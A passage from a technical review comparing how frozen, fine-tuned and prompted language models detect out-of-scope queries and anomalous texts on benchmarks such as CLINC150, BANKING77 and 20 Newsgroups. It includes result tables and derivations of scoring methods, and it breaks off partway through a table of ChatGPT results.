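| LLaMA-7B | 0.891 (58.7%) | 0.896 (56.8%) | 0.887 (73.8%) | 0.895 (68.0%) |
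| LLaMA-13B | 0.903 (51.4%) | 0.905 (40.8%) | 0.922 (73.0%) | 0.942 (48.5%) |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.910 (42.4%) | 0.895 (47.2%) | 0.928 (52.3%) | 0.926 (45.8%) |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.956 (20.0%) | 0.951 (25.5%) | 0.976 (7.6%) | 0.959 (18.2%) |

The largest model is clearly the best on every measure. With cosine distance, LLaMA-7B accepts almost three quarters of the travel queries it should reject, while LLaMA-65B accepts about one in thirteen. The frozen 65B model also comes close to a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the labels, which has cosine AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.978. On these two domains, using a model with about nine times as many parameters therefore works nearly as well as fine-tuning the smaller one on labelled examples. These results are the best evidence that scale improves near-shift detection.

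Below 65B, results improve much less consistently with scale. Cosine AUROC rises at every step, but on banking it gains only 0.019 from 7B to 30B, a more than fourfold increase in size, and then 0.046 from 30B to 65B, where the size roughly doubles. Mahalanobis AUROC falls between 13B and 30B in both domains, from 0.905 to 0.895 on banking and from 0.942 to 0.926 on travel. FPR95 on banking also gets worse. The covariance problem may explain some of this, but a test with only about fifteen intents per domain is also noisy, and the published averages don't include a measure of spread.

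Liu and colleagues describe the result at 65B as a "dramatic performance surge". The jump is real in their data, but they tested only one model above 30B. Their results therefore can't distinguish a sudden change at some threshold of size from a steady improvement with noise, or from something particular to LLaMA-65B. Testing a second model family of similar size would help. Hardware requirements also weaken the practical case for 65B despite its AUROC, since running it took four 80-gigabyte GPUs and the 7B model needed one.

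Liu and colleagues plotted LLaMA-7B's embeddings in two dimensions using UMAP, which reduces long vectors to a few coordinates. Texts from different datasets formed separate groups, but the known and unseen banking queries were mixed together, which shows why near shifts are difficult. Frozen RoBERTa has the same problem. LLaMA-7B still gets an AUROC of about 0.89 on these queries, so the full vectors must hold information that the plot loses.

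Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on these near shifts only after fine-tuning it, so the table can't show whether a frozen LLaMA beats a frozen encoder. That comparison has to come from a neighbouring field.

### Topic benchmarks without class labels

In text anomaly detection, a detector is given a collection of normal texts and then scores new texts by how unusual they are. Researchers usually build a test from a classification dataset by calling one or more of its classes normal and treating another as the anomaly. This is close to a near shift because both kinds of text come from the same source, except that the detector isn't given the class labels of the normal texts.

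This matters much less for a frozen model than for the comparison with small encoders. The nearest-neighbour and cosine scores never use class labels, and in the LLaMA results above, cosine did about as well as Mahalanobis, which does use them. An encoder, however, needs labels to learn to detect near shifts, so these benchmarks test BERT in its weakest mode.

The broadest comparison comes from Xiao and Fan (2026), in *TEXT-ADBENCH*. They combined 33 embeddings with ten detectors. Four of their datasets concern topics:

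- In 20 Newsgroups, the anomalies are posts from the group for items on sale, and the other 19 groups are normal.
- In Reuters, a set of newswire stories, two classes are normal and all the others are anomalies.
- In WOS, a set of abstracts of scientific papers, psychology is normal and six other fields are anomalies.
- In DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia entries, one class is normal and four others are anomalies. They repeat this with five different normal classes.

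Their LLaMA and Mistral models (Mistral is another family of decoder-only models) come from LLM2Vec, a project that retrains decoders to produce embeddings. Each has three versions. The first is trained to predict masked words. The second adds contrastive training on unlabelled sentences, and the third adds contrastive training on labelled pairs instead. None is trained on the benchmark's data, so they count as frozen here, but they have had extra training that LLaMA-65B did not have in the test above.

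The table shows the third version, which ranked best overall. Each figure is the average AUROC over all ten detectors, and the DBpedia column also averages over the five choices of normal class.

| Model | Vector used | 20 Newsgroups | Reuters | WOS | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | First token | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| BERT-large | Average | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Last token | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
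| LLaMA-2-7B | Average | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Last token | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Average | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | Last token | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | Average | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Not disclosed | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

On Reuters and DBpedia, the larger models beat the better version of BERT by 0.06 to 0.12. On WOS, BERT does slightly worse than chance, and the best large model reaches 0.67, which is still poor.

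Averaging over ten detectors understates how well BERT can do, because some of them suit its vectors badly. On DBpedia, BERT's averaged vectors got an AUROC of 0.67 with ECOD, which looks at each dimension separately, but 0.94 with LOF (local outlier factor), which compares how crowded the area around a text is with the areas around its neighbours. With LOF, BERT beat the average of all 33 embeddings on Reuters (0.89 against 0.81), DBpedia (0.94 against 0.93) and 20 Newsgroups (0.59 against 0.55), even though 30 of the 33 come from large models. It was worse only on WOS (0.59 against 0.62).

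The best of the 33 embeddings beat BERT with LOF on all four datasets, reaching 0.94 on Reuters and 0.99 on DBpedia. However, those scores come from choosing the best embedding for each dataset after seeing the test results, which nobody can do for a new deployment. A fair summary is that a good large embedding is better than BERT on these topics, and a typical one with a good detector is about equal to it.

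*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested fewer models but covered three more news datasets. It compared BERT-base with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, treating one news category as the anomaly and training the detectors on 70% of the normal articles. The anomalous category was world news in AG News and entertainment in BBC News. The table shows LOF and LUNAR, the two detectors that gave the highest AUROCs for both embeddings on all three datasets. LUNAR is a small neural network that learns from the distances between neighbouring texts.

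| Dataset | BERT-base, LOF | OpenAI, LOF | BERT-base, LUNAR | OpenAI, LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.769 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.973 |
| N24News | 0.670 | 0.781 | 0.628 | 0.832 |

OpenAI's embeddings score highest on all three datasets, by a wide margin on two. The gap on N24News is hard to interpret because its articles average 1,034 tokens and BERT reads at most 512, so BERT misses about half of a typical article. AG News is a cleaner test because its texts average only 40 tokens, and the gap there is still about 0.15.

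Scale alone may not explain this gap. OpenAI has not published the size or design of its embedding models, and unlike BERT, they were built specifically to produce embeddings. Li and colleagues point to the length of the vectors (3,072 numbers against BERT's 768), but the two models differ in too many ways to single out one difference as the cause.

The other reason is that some of BERT's weakness comes from being frozen. Li and colleagues also ran DATE, which trains a transformer on the normal texts, without labels, to detect replaced words. It reached 0.812 on AG News and 0.749 on N24News, better than any of the detectors that used frozen BERT vectors. OpenAI's embeddings with LUNAR still scored higher than DATE on all three news datasets.

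Neither benchmark includes a large model newer than 2024, even though Xiao and Fan revised theirs in August 2026. Embedding models built on newer decoders may well do better.

### How much depends on pooling

Pooling turns the vectors of a text's tokens into one vector for the whole text. In principle, the last token's vector is the right choice for a decoder. Xiao and Fan found that it did, on average, beat both the plain and the weighted mean of the token vectors for most of their models, but individual results varied widely in both directions.

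On WOS, switching from the last token to the average lowers LLaMA-2's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.50 but raises LLaMA-3's from 0.56 to 0.64. The version of LLaMA-3 with contrastive training on unlabelled sentences is even more sensitive to this choice. On DBpedia it gets 0.71 with the last token, well below BERT, and 0.83 with the average, equal to BERT. These differences are as large as most of the differences between models.

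BERT is just as sensitive to the choice of embedding. On Reuters, its first token gives 0.60 and its average gives 0.80, so LLaMA-2 beats it by 0.30 or by 0.10 depending on which is used. The first token is the usual choice for encoders, and it makes sense after fine-tuning because the classification layer takes that token's embedding as input, so training shapes it. In a frozen BERT, the first token's embedding has not been trained for this purpose.

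Averaging token embeddings can also hide differences between texts, as Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) show with a toy example in *AP-OOD*. Every known text in the example has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an unknown text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two texts, although they have no token in common.

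Their remedy is to let the detector learn which tokens to weigh. They first write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions $w_j$:

$$d^2 = \sum_j \left(w_j^\top \bar z - w_j^\top \mu\right)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the token vectors $z_s$ of the text, and $\mu$ is the average over all known texts. They then replace $\bar z$ with a separate weighted average for each direction:

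$$\bar z_j = \sum_s a_{s,j}\, z_s, \qquad a_{s,j} = \frac{e^{\beta z_s^\top w_j}}{\sum_{t} e^{\beta z_t^\top w_j}}$$

Tokens that point along $w_j$ now count for more, and $\mu$ changes in the same way. If $\beta$ is zero, all tokens count equally and the score reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, provided there are as many directions as dimensions. The detector learns the directions from known texts only, and the language model stays frozen.

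Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model trained to summarise BBC articles. The OOD texts included CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are also news but come from different publishers. On these articles, the Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors had an FPR95 of 92.2%, compared with 12.9% for the learned pooling. On a translation model, the average FPR95 improved much less, from 80.5% to 75.3%.

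None of these tests uses intents or news topics, and the only decoder-only model tested, Pythia-160M, is smaller than BERT-large. So it is unclear how much learned pooling would help a LLaMA on near shifts. But the PEGASUS result means that a frozen model can score poorly because of the pooling, even when its token vectors contain the needed information.

### Where larger models gain little or nothing

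The clearest failure is on 20 Newsgroups, where OpenAI's largest embedding model has an average AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.55 for BERT and 0.56 for GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The best result is 0.72, from the version of Mistral with the least embedding training, and most of the other large models fall between 0.47 and 0.63. The anomalous posts, which offer things for sale, probably look normal because the other groups discuss the same things, such as computer hardware. The 19 topics counted as normal also leave little empty space where an anomaly could stand out. However, frozen models of every size distinguish 20 Newsgroups posts almost perfectly from OOD texts that come from other datasets.

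Size alone also does little if the model has had the wrong training. The LLaMA-2 version that learned only to predict masked words has about twenty times as many parameters as BERT-large, but it scored only 0.61 to 0.65 on Reuters and 0.69 to 0.75 on DBpedia, depending on the pooling. BERT's averaged vectors scored 0.80 on Reuters and 0.83 on DBpedia. After contrastive training on unlabelled sentences, the same LLaMA-2 scored 0.92 on Reuters with last-token pooling.

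Small models show a similar gap. Replacing MiniLM with the decoder SmolLM hurt the detector of Xu and colleagues on their other two datasets, as it had on BANKING77. With 75% of the intents known, the OOS F1 fell from 87.1 to 71.8 on CLINC150 and from 75.6 to 28.7 on StackOverflow, a set of short technical questions in 20 classes. Rejecting every StackOverflow question would score about 40.

Results are mixed outside topics and intents. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested spam, fake news and offensive language, with about 3% anomalies in each dataset. It averaged the token vectors of two raw decoders, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also left the anomalies in the detectors' training data, so a detector can't treat all of that data as normal.

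On email spam, MiniLM with nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.967, as good as any of the larger models. Spam is full of odd spellings and links, which even a small model represents well. No model did well on hate speech, where the best AUROC was 0.64, from one of OpenAI's models, and Llama was at chance with the same nearest-neighbour detector.

INNE, which measures how isolated a text is from its neighbours, was the steadiest of the eight detectors tested, so it can be used for an overall comparison. Its average score over five of the six datasets was 0.69 with BERT-base, 0.73 with both MiniLM and Qwen, 0.76 with Llama, and 0.80 with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Qwen thus scored no higher than MiniLM, despite having 68 times as many parameters. The averages exclude hate speech, where the tuned results for Qwen are identical to those for Llama, apparently by mistake.

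Qwen is also much slower. Cao and colleagues embedded the 3,578 emails in 746 seconds with Qwen and 3.6 seconds with MiniLM on the same consumer GPU.

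## The view that generative fine-tuning improves detection

A frozen LLaMA did well on near shifts only at 65 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a smaller model takes less compute, but training encoders on labels helps them detect unseen classes while making them worse at detecting text from other sources. Supporters of generative fine-tuning think a decoder-only model can avoid most of this loss because it is still trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining. One method trains the model to write the class name of each known text. A newer one trains it to generate the known texts themselves and needs no labels.

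### Writing the class name

Liu and colleagues put each ID text into a short template with an input part and an output part, and train LLaMA-7B to write the class name in the output. For a text $x$ and a class name made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the training maximises

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Only the tokens of the class name count towards the loss, so the model is not trained to predict the query. At test time, a classification is correct only if the model writes the exact name.

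They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In LLaMA-7B, $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it has about 17 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have only 131,072. Liu and colleagues chose this rank and trained a separate $B$ and $A$ for four matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. That makes about 17 million trained numbers in total, or 0.25% of the model.

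For MSP and the energy score, Liu and colleagues use the logit of each class name's first token, such as "posi" for "positive". This works badly on a frozen model. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write class names, and MSP's detection result on the banking queries rises from 0.720 to 0.936.

The table shows AUROC for the tuned LLaMA-7B on the held-out banking and travel intents of CLINC150, with FPR95 in brackets for cosine distance.

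| Domain | Labelled queries per intent | ID accuracy | Cosine | Mahalanobis | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 1 | 58.9% | 0.905 (51.0%) | 0.500 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| Banking | 5 | 88.2% | 0.962 (25.5%) | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Banking | 10 | 94.9% | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.937 | 0.902 | 0.919 |
| Banking | All | 97.3% | 0.964 (14.7%) | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| Travel | 1 | 52.6% | 0.910 (48.1%) | 0.500 | 0.767 | 0.780 |
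| Travel | 5 | 96.4% | 0.974 (14.8%) | 0.897 | 0.886 | 0.875 |
| Travel | 10 | 98.4% | 0.982 (7.8%) | 0.975 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| Travel | All | 99.1% | 0.978 (4.9%) | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.948 |

With all the labels, the tuned 7B model about matches the frozen 65B one on cosine AUROC and is slightly better on FPR95 in both domains. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the larger LLaMAs, so it is unknown whether combining scale and tuning would improve detection more than either does alone.

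In the few-shot experiments, five queries per intent already give cosine AUROCs within 0.004 of the full-data figures, and ten give slightly higher ones. FPR95 takes longer to settle, and on banking it falls from 25.5% with five queries to 15.7% with ten. The few-shot results are probably the most useful in the paper for someone building an assistant who can write ten examples per intent but not a hundred.

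Fine-tuning on one query per intent raises the 7B model's cosine AUROCs only from 0.891 and 0.887, when frozen, to 0.905 and 0.910. The comparison is a little unfair to tuning, because Liu and colleagues also cut the stored ID texts to one per intent, while the frozen model could compare each new query with a full validation set.

Fine-tuning has almost nothing to improve on far shifts. With full data, the tuned model's AUROC was between 0.993 and 0.995 on SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups with either distance, and its FPR95 never exceeded 0.7%. This is the method's main attraction, since a RoBERTa tuned on 20 Newsgroups accepts far more OOD texts than a frozen one. Detection is worse with very few labels. On SST-2 with cosine distance, the one-shot model accepted 25.0% of OOD texts, against 0.6% for the frozen model. Part of that gap may again come from the smaller store.

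Detection also depends on the choice of model. On the banking queries with full data, the cosine AUROC was 0.932 for OPT-6.7B (an older decoder-only model from Meta), 0.964 for LLaMA-7B and 0.970 for LLaMA2-7B. OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B are nearly the same size but differ by 0.032, compared with a gap of 0.046 between frozen LLaMA-30B and frozen LLaMA-65B.

### Generative against discriminative tuning

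These results don't show that the generative objective is responsible, because a LLaMA with an ordinary classification layer might do just as well. To check, Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's output layer with a new classifier, trained this model on the same data and compared the two models throughout training. The generative model overfitted less, and every detector worked better on it, with the largest gains for the two distance scores.

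They explain this through the embeddings. Generative and discriminative tuning both sort the ID texts into one cluster per class, but the OOD texts stay away from the clusters after generative tuning, whereas in a discriminatively tuned RoBERTa they end up between the clusters. One plausible reason is that the generative model keeps its original output layer, so tuning only has to move each text's last vector towards a word that the model can already produce. A new classifier starts from random weights, and training it can move the embeddings in any direction that separates the classes.

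However, the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with SST-2 as the only ID dataset. SST-2 has two classes, and the OOD texts come from other datasets, so the test covers only far shifts. The results are reasonable evidence that generative tuning does less damage than discriminative tuning, but they don't show whether a discriminatively tuned LLaMA would be worse on held-out banking intents, where tuning matters most.

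Generative tuning doesn't remove overfitting either. In the same study, detection on far shifts sometimes got worse as training continued, mostly with MSP and the energy score. Liu and colleagues stopped a run early when validation results had fallen for six epochs in a row, though never before epoch 15. Their conclusion that generative tuning has solved the problem is too strong for one dataset with two classes.

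### Comparing the model before and after tuning

Zhang and colleagues drop the labels. They tune a large model to write the ID texts themselves, then score a new text $x$ by the ratio of two probabilities:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the untuned model assigns to the whole text and $p_{\text{tuned}}$ is the probability after tuning. If tuning makes a text much more probable, the text resembles the tuning data and its ratio is low. Unlike the earlier scores, this one is high for OOD texts, so the system rejects a text when the ratio is above the threshold.

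The justification is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics about choosing between two hypotheses. Suppose that ID texts come from a distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ and OOD texts from another, $p_{\text{out}}$. Consider the rule that rejects every text in the set

$$R = \left\{x : \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c\right\}$$

and suppose that it wrongly rejects a share $\alpha$ of ID texts. Let $R'$ be the set of texts that some rival rule rejects, and let that rule also reject at most $\alpha$ of ID texts. The two rules disagree only about texts in one set and not in the other. Any text in $R$ but not in $R'$ has $p_{\text{out}} > c\,p_{\text{in}}$, and any text in $R'$ but not in $R$ has $p_{\text{out}} \le c\,p_{\text{in}}$. Therefore

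$$P_{\text{out}}(R \setminus R') \ \ge\ c\,P_{\text{in}}(R \setminus R') \ \ge\ c\,P_{\text{in}}(R' \setminus R) \ \ge\ P_{\text{out}}(R' \setminus R)$$

The middle step holds because $R$ contains at least as much ID probability as $R'$. The ratio rule therefore detects at least as many OOD texts as any other rule with the same number of false alarms.

The lemma requires the true distributions, which are unknown. The tuned model is a sensible estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$, since it was trained to maximise the probability of ID texts. For $p_{\text{out}}$, Zhang and colleagues substitute the base model, on the grounds that it was trained on enough text to represent human language in general. This substitution is the weak point of the argument, because the ratio is optimal only to the extent that the base model is close to the true $p_{\text{out}}$. People who write to a bank's assistant mostly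 ask about banking, so for near shifts the right $p_{\text{out}}$ would be much narrower than anything the base model represents.

### A worked example, and the problem with raw likelihood

Suppose the transfer assistant's model was fine-tuned on transfer requests. "Send 50 to my sister" has five tokens. If the base model gives each token a probability of 1/16, the whole text has probability $(1/16)^5 = 2^{-20}$. If tuning raises each token's probability to 1/4, the text has probability $2^{-10}$, and the ratio of the base probability to the tuned one is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. The table adds three more queries, also with invented numbers.

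| Query | Truth | Base model | Tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send 50 to my sister | ID | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-10}$ |
| Please move 200 from my savings account to my current account | ID | $2^{-42}$ | $2^{-24}$ | $2^{-18}$ |
| What is in my account? | OOD | $2^{-16}$ | $2^{-13}$ | $2^{-3}$ |
| Is it raining? | OOD | $2^{-14}$ | $2^{-17}$ | $2^{3}$ |

A threshold of 1/64 ($2^{-6}$) on the ratio of the two models' probabilities separates the four queries correctly. The tuned model's probability alone fails because each extra token lowers it, so the long transfer request ranks last, 128 times less probable than the question about rain. Length lowers the base model's probability in much the same way, so most of the effect cancels in the ratio. The balance query is harder to detect than the rain query because it shares words with transfer requests, and tuning has made those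 words more probable.

Using the probability alone is equivalent to assuming that $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same for every text, including random strings of characters. This raw likelihood is the score that had an AUROC of 0.008 for 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, because language models favour short texts. Zhang and colleagues got 0.002 against Multi30K, a set of image captions, but 0.755 against IMDB, whose reviews are long. (Their notation for this score refers to the untuned model, although the argument about a constant $p_{\text{out}}$ concerns the tuned one.)

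The Llama 2 7B ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on all three pairs. This is an impressive fix, but it hardly improves on a frozen RoBERTa, which already separates these datasets almost perfectly.

Length still affects the ratio in one way. If tuning doubles the probability of every token in an ID text, the ratio is 1/32 for a five-token query and about $10^{-15}$ for a fifty-token post. Long texts therefore supply far more evidence than short ones, and user queries are short, averaging about eight tokens in CLINC150.

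### Near shifts with the likelihood ratio

The next table gives the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for their near-shift tests. The last column shows results for the labelled encoder of Podolskiy and colleagues, which Zhang's group re-ran on the same splits.

| Dataset | Raw likelihood, Llama 2 7B | Ratio, Llama 2 7B | Ratio, Mistral-7B | Ratio, Llama 2 13B | RoBERTa with labels, Mahalanobis |
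|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.915 | 0.982 |

The ratio does better than the raw likelihood on every dataset. It nearly ties with the labelled encoder on ROSTD, scores up to 0.017 higher on SNIPS, and scores at least 0.065 lower on CLINC150. That last difference understates the gap, since FPR95 on CLINC150 is 38.4% for the 7B ratio and 9.2% for the encoder.

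Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of labelled classes. CLINC150 has 150 ID intents, SNIPS has five after they hold out two, and ROSTD has about a dozen. The more classes there are, the more a method that uses labels can learn from them. This fits Podolskiy and colleagues' finding that each intent has its own direction in a tuned RoBERTa.

The explanation is plausible, but three datasets can't establish it because they differ in much more than their number of classes. CLINC150's intents span ten domains, so a model tuned on them learns something fairly close to everyday requests in general, which reduces its contrast with the base model. That would make the ratio less effective even without class labels. Rerunning both methods on CLINC150 reduced to five intents would help to separate the two explanations.

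SNIPS is also the easiest case for the ratio, since holding out the weather and restaurant intents comes close to a change of domain. The ratio is outperformed on CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries, which are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues did not test the ratio on held-out intents within a single domain, such as banking, which is the kind of near shift where LLaMA-7B tuned to write class names reached 0.964.

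The table also gives little support to the idea that a larger model improves the ratio. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changes the AUROC by 0.002 at most. The paper's case for scale depends on a comparison with smaller models. Jin and colleagues found in 2022 that the same ratio, computed with GPT-2, did worse than a contrastive method, and Llama 2 reverses that result on all three datasets. A ratio between two small LSTM models scores 0.883 on CLINC150 in this paper, but Podolskiy and colleagues reported 0.914 for their LSTM ratio. If the higher figure is right, Llama 2 adds almost nothing on this dataset.

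The big advantage of the ratio is that it needs no labels. It was the best of the paper's label-free methods on all three datasets. It also takes little work to set up for anyone who has already tuned a model on their own texts, although each query needs two passes, one with the LoRA correction and one without.

### When the base model is a poor stand-in

Zhang and colleagues tested detection of OOD text that is not ordinary language by using spam. They tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages only and scored a mixture of legitimate messages and spam. With the 7B model, the likelihood ratio had AUROCs of 0.991 on the Enron emails and 0.967 on the LingSpam emails, against 0.721 and 0.552 for the raw likelihood. On text messages, the raw likelihood did better, with 0.960 against 0.866 for the ratio.

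They attribute this to spammers misspelling words on purpose to get past filters. A misspelled message is improbable under the tuned model, so raw likelihood can detect it, but it is also improbable under the base model, so the ratio cancels the signal. The larger 13B model did worse, with a ratio AUROC of 0.810. When they also tuned the numerator model on spam, so that it represented the actual OOD texts, the 7B ratio reached 1.000. One would expect this from the lemma, but this tuning requires examples of the texts the system should reject.

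The ratio also struggles with questions to a specialised chatbot. Zhang and colleagues took MetaMath-7B, a Llama 2 model tuned to solve maths problems, and tried to detect general questions from other datasets. With competition maths problems as ID and yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset as OOD, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130, far worse than chance. They attribute this to the questions being short and uninformative.

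Zhang and colleagues' fix is to have the tuned model write an answer and to score that too. MetaMath does sums when asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, and including odd answers like this in the ratio adds evidence that the question is OOD. Scoring the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.751. For a legal chatbot and the same BoolQ questions, however, this gave an AUROC of 0.131, while scoring the answer by itself gave 0.888. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer by itself, which never fell below chance in their main results. In the full results it fell below chance once, at 0.496 with the 13B MetaMath, and it was not the best version for the maths model. Someone deploying such a chatbot would need OOD examples to choose a version, which the method was meant to avoid.

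These failures are on far shifts, which are supposed to be easy to detect. The comparison omits the obvious alternative, a distance between frozen embeddings, so it is unclear whether the questions are hard to detect or the ratio is a poor way to detect them.

### Training a model to reject

A simpler idea is to tune the model to write a special label when no intent fits. This removes the need for a threshold, but the training data has to contain queries with that label. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* tunes Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on BANKING77 data that has no such queries. The prompt listed the known intents and offered an "unknown" label, but every training query had a known intent, so "unknown" was never the right answer during training.

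With a quarter of the intents known, the tuned model's accuracy was 26.0%. The known intents make up 24.7% of the test queries, so a model that got every known query right and rejected almost nothing would score about the same. A model that rejected every query would score about 75%. With three quarters of the intents known, accuracy rose to 70.0%, mostly because fewer queries needed rejecting.

The same tuned Llama did much better as a source of embeddings. With the paper's ellipsoid boundaries around each intent, its accuracy was 83.7% when a quarter of the intents were known, against 85.8% for BERT with the same boundaries. The gap widened when three quarters were known, to 73.7% against 82.0%. The Llama runs kept the settings of the BERT experiments, which may not suit a much larger model. Without tuning, the 8B model's embeddings were not competitive, with accuracy of 54.2% when a quarter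 of the intents were known and 25.3% when three quarters were.

The tendency not to write "unknown" seems to be part of a wider problem with supervised tuning. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder-only model, to choose between ten tasks of an AI assistant, then changed the list of tasks in the prompt. When they split one task into three narrower ones, the untuned model was right 40.2% of the time and the tuned model 0%, because it kept writing the old labels. On five new tasks, tuning cut accuracy from 63.0% to 44.5%.

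Reinforcement learning avoided this. Feng and colleagues had the model write a line of reasoning and an answer, and rewarded it for the right format and the right label. Accuracy was 83.1% on the split task and 90.6% on the new ones, but fell by two points on the original ten. They measured whether the model picks a newly described intent, not whether it rejects a query that fits none. A model that follows the list in its prompt instead of a memorised set of labels is probably also more likely to use an "unknown" option, but this should be tested.

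Negative examples can also come from ID data. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* uses each training query twice. The first copy comes with three candidate intents proposed by a small classifier, and the target is the query's true intent. The second comes with three random intents that exclude the true one, and the target is "out of scope". Five queries per intent were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to learn to reject a query when none of the listed intents fits, without seeing a real OOS query.

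The most important test used 6,492 real messages to a deployed assistant with 42 intents. When the large model judged every message, tuning raised OOS recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and left precision almost unchanged (51.4% and 50.8%). In-scope accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.6%. These are clear gains, but about half of the model's rejections were still wrong. Tuning lowered in-scope accuracy on all three public HINT3 chatbots, for example from 80.6% to 74.3% for the mattress shop and from 59.9% to 54.7% for the gaming site.

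The random candidates may account for some of this. Three random intents are usually nothing like the query, so they are easy to reject, and the model gets little practice with near misses. An alternative is to generate new OOD texts, as Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did with Llama 3 70B in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They used the texts for discriminative tuning of Llama 2 13B, with an added classification layer that sorts texts into two known classes and one OOD class.

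Errors on far shifts again fell to almost nothing, with an FPR95 of 0% on maths and coding problems. For near shifts, the most relevant test treats one category of harmful chatbot replies as ID and other categories from the same dataset as OOD. FPR95 was 55.8% on one pair of held-out categories and 66.4% on another. A model trained on the real OOD texts got 22.0% and 50.6%, so even training on real examples leaves many errors. The baselines accepted about 90% or more of the OOD texts on both pairs, but they were all scores based on a classifier's outputs. Abbas and colleagues left out cosine and Mahalanobis distance, the strongest detectors in the LLaMA experiments.

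Most of these experiments use models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and newer models may learn more from the same labels. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) measured how far a commercial model given only a prompt fell short of published methods on classification tasks, and how much of that gap other approaches could close. With 500 training labels, Qwen3.8-27B tuned with LoRA closed a median of 97% of the gap, while encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa tuned on the same labels closed 59%. Most of the tasks have no out-of-scope class, so this is evidence about learning to classify from few labels, where encoders are weakest, and only indirect evidence about rejecting queries that fit no class.

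## The view that a prompted model can judge scope itself

Every method so far needs text from the known classes, either as stored examples for a distance score or as training data for tuning. Supporters of prompting think a large model can do without it because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about subjects such as banks, flights and alarms. In their view, a developer should only have to list the assistant's intents and ask the model whether a new query fits one of them. The developer could then add an intent by adding it to the list, without retraining the model.

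The first tests, with ChatGPT, went badly. Results have improved a lot since, but even models from late 2026 assign an intent to many queries that fit none.

### The prompt and the verdict

Suppose the bank's transfer assistant supports three intents. A prompt for it could read:

> You sort messages for a bank's transfer service. The service supports these intents: send_money, schedule_transfer, cancel_transfer. Reply with the intent that matches the message. If none matches, reply "unknown". Message: Did my transfer to Anna arrive?

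The right reply is "unknown", because this service can't track transfers. A prompt like this one, which gives only the intent names, is called zero-shot. A few-shot prompt adds sample queries after each name, such as "stop the payment I made this morning" after cancel_transfer. With names alone, the model has to infer which queries each intent covers.

The model replies that a query is in or out of scope but gives no score, so each prompt has a single operating point. A bank that wants to reject more queries can move the threshold on a distance score, but it has to reword a prompt and test again.

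### ChatGPT against tuned encoders

In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used the usual splits of BANKING77 and CLINC150, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents known, and listed only the known intents in the prompt. They compared it with fine-tuned encoders, including KNN-CL and UniNL. Both train with a contrastive loss that pulls each query towards its nearest neighbours from the same intent, and UniNL also scores new queries by nearest-neighbour distance.

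The table shows the zero-shot results on BANKING77. All columns are OOS F1 except the first column of results.

| Intents known | ChatGPT, OOS recall | ChatGPT | KNN-CL | UniNL | Reject every query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39.1 | 55.2 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 86 |
| 50% | 22.2 | 33.8 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 67 |
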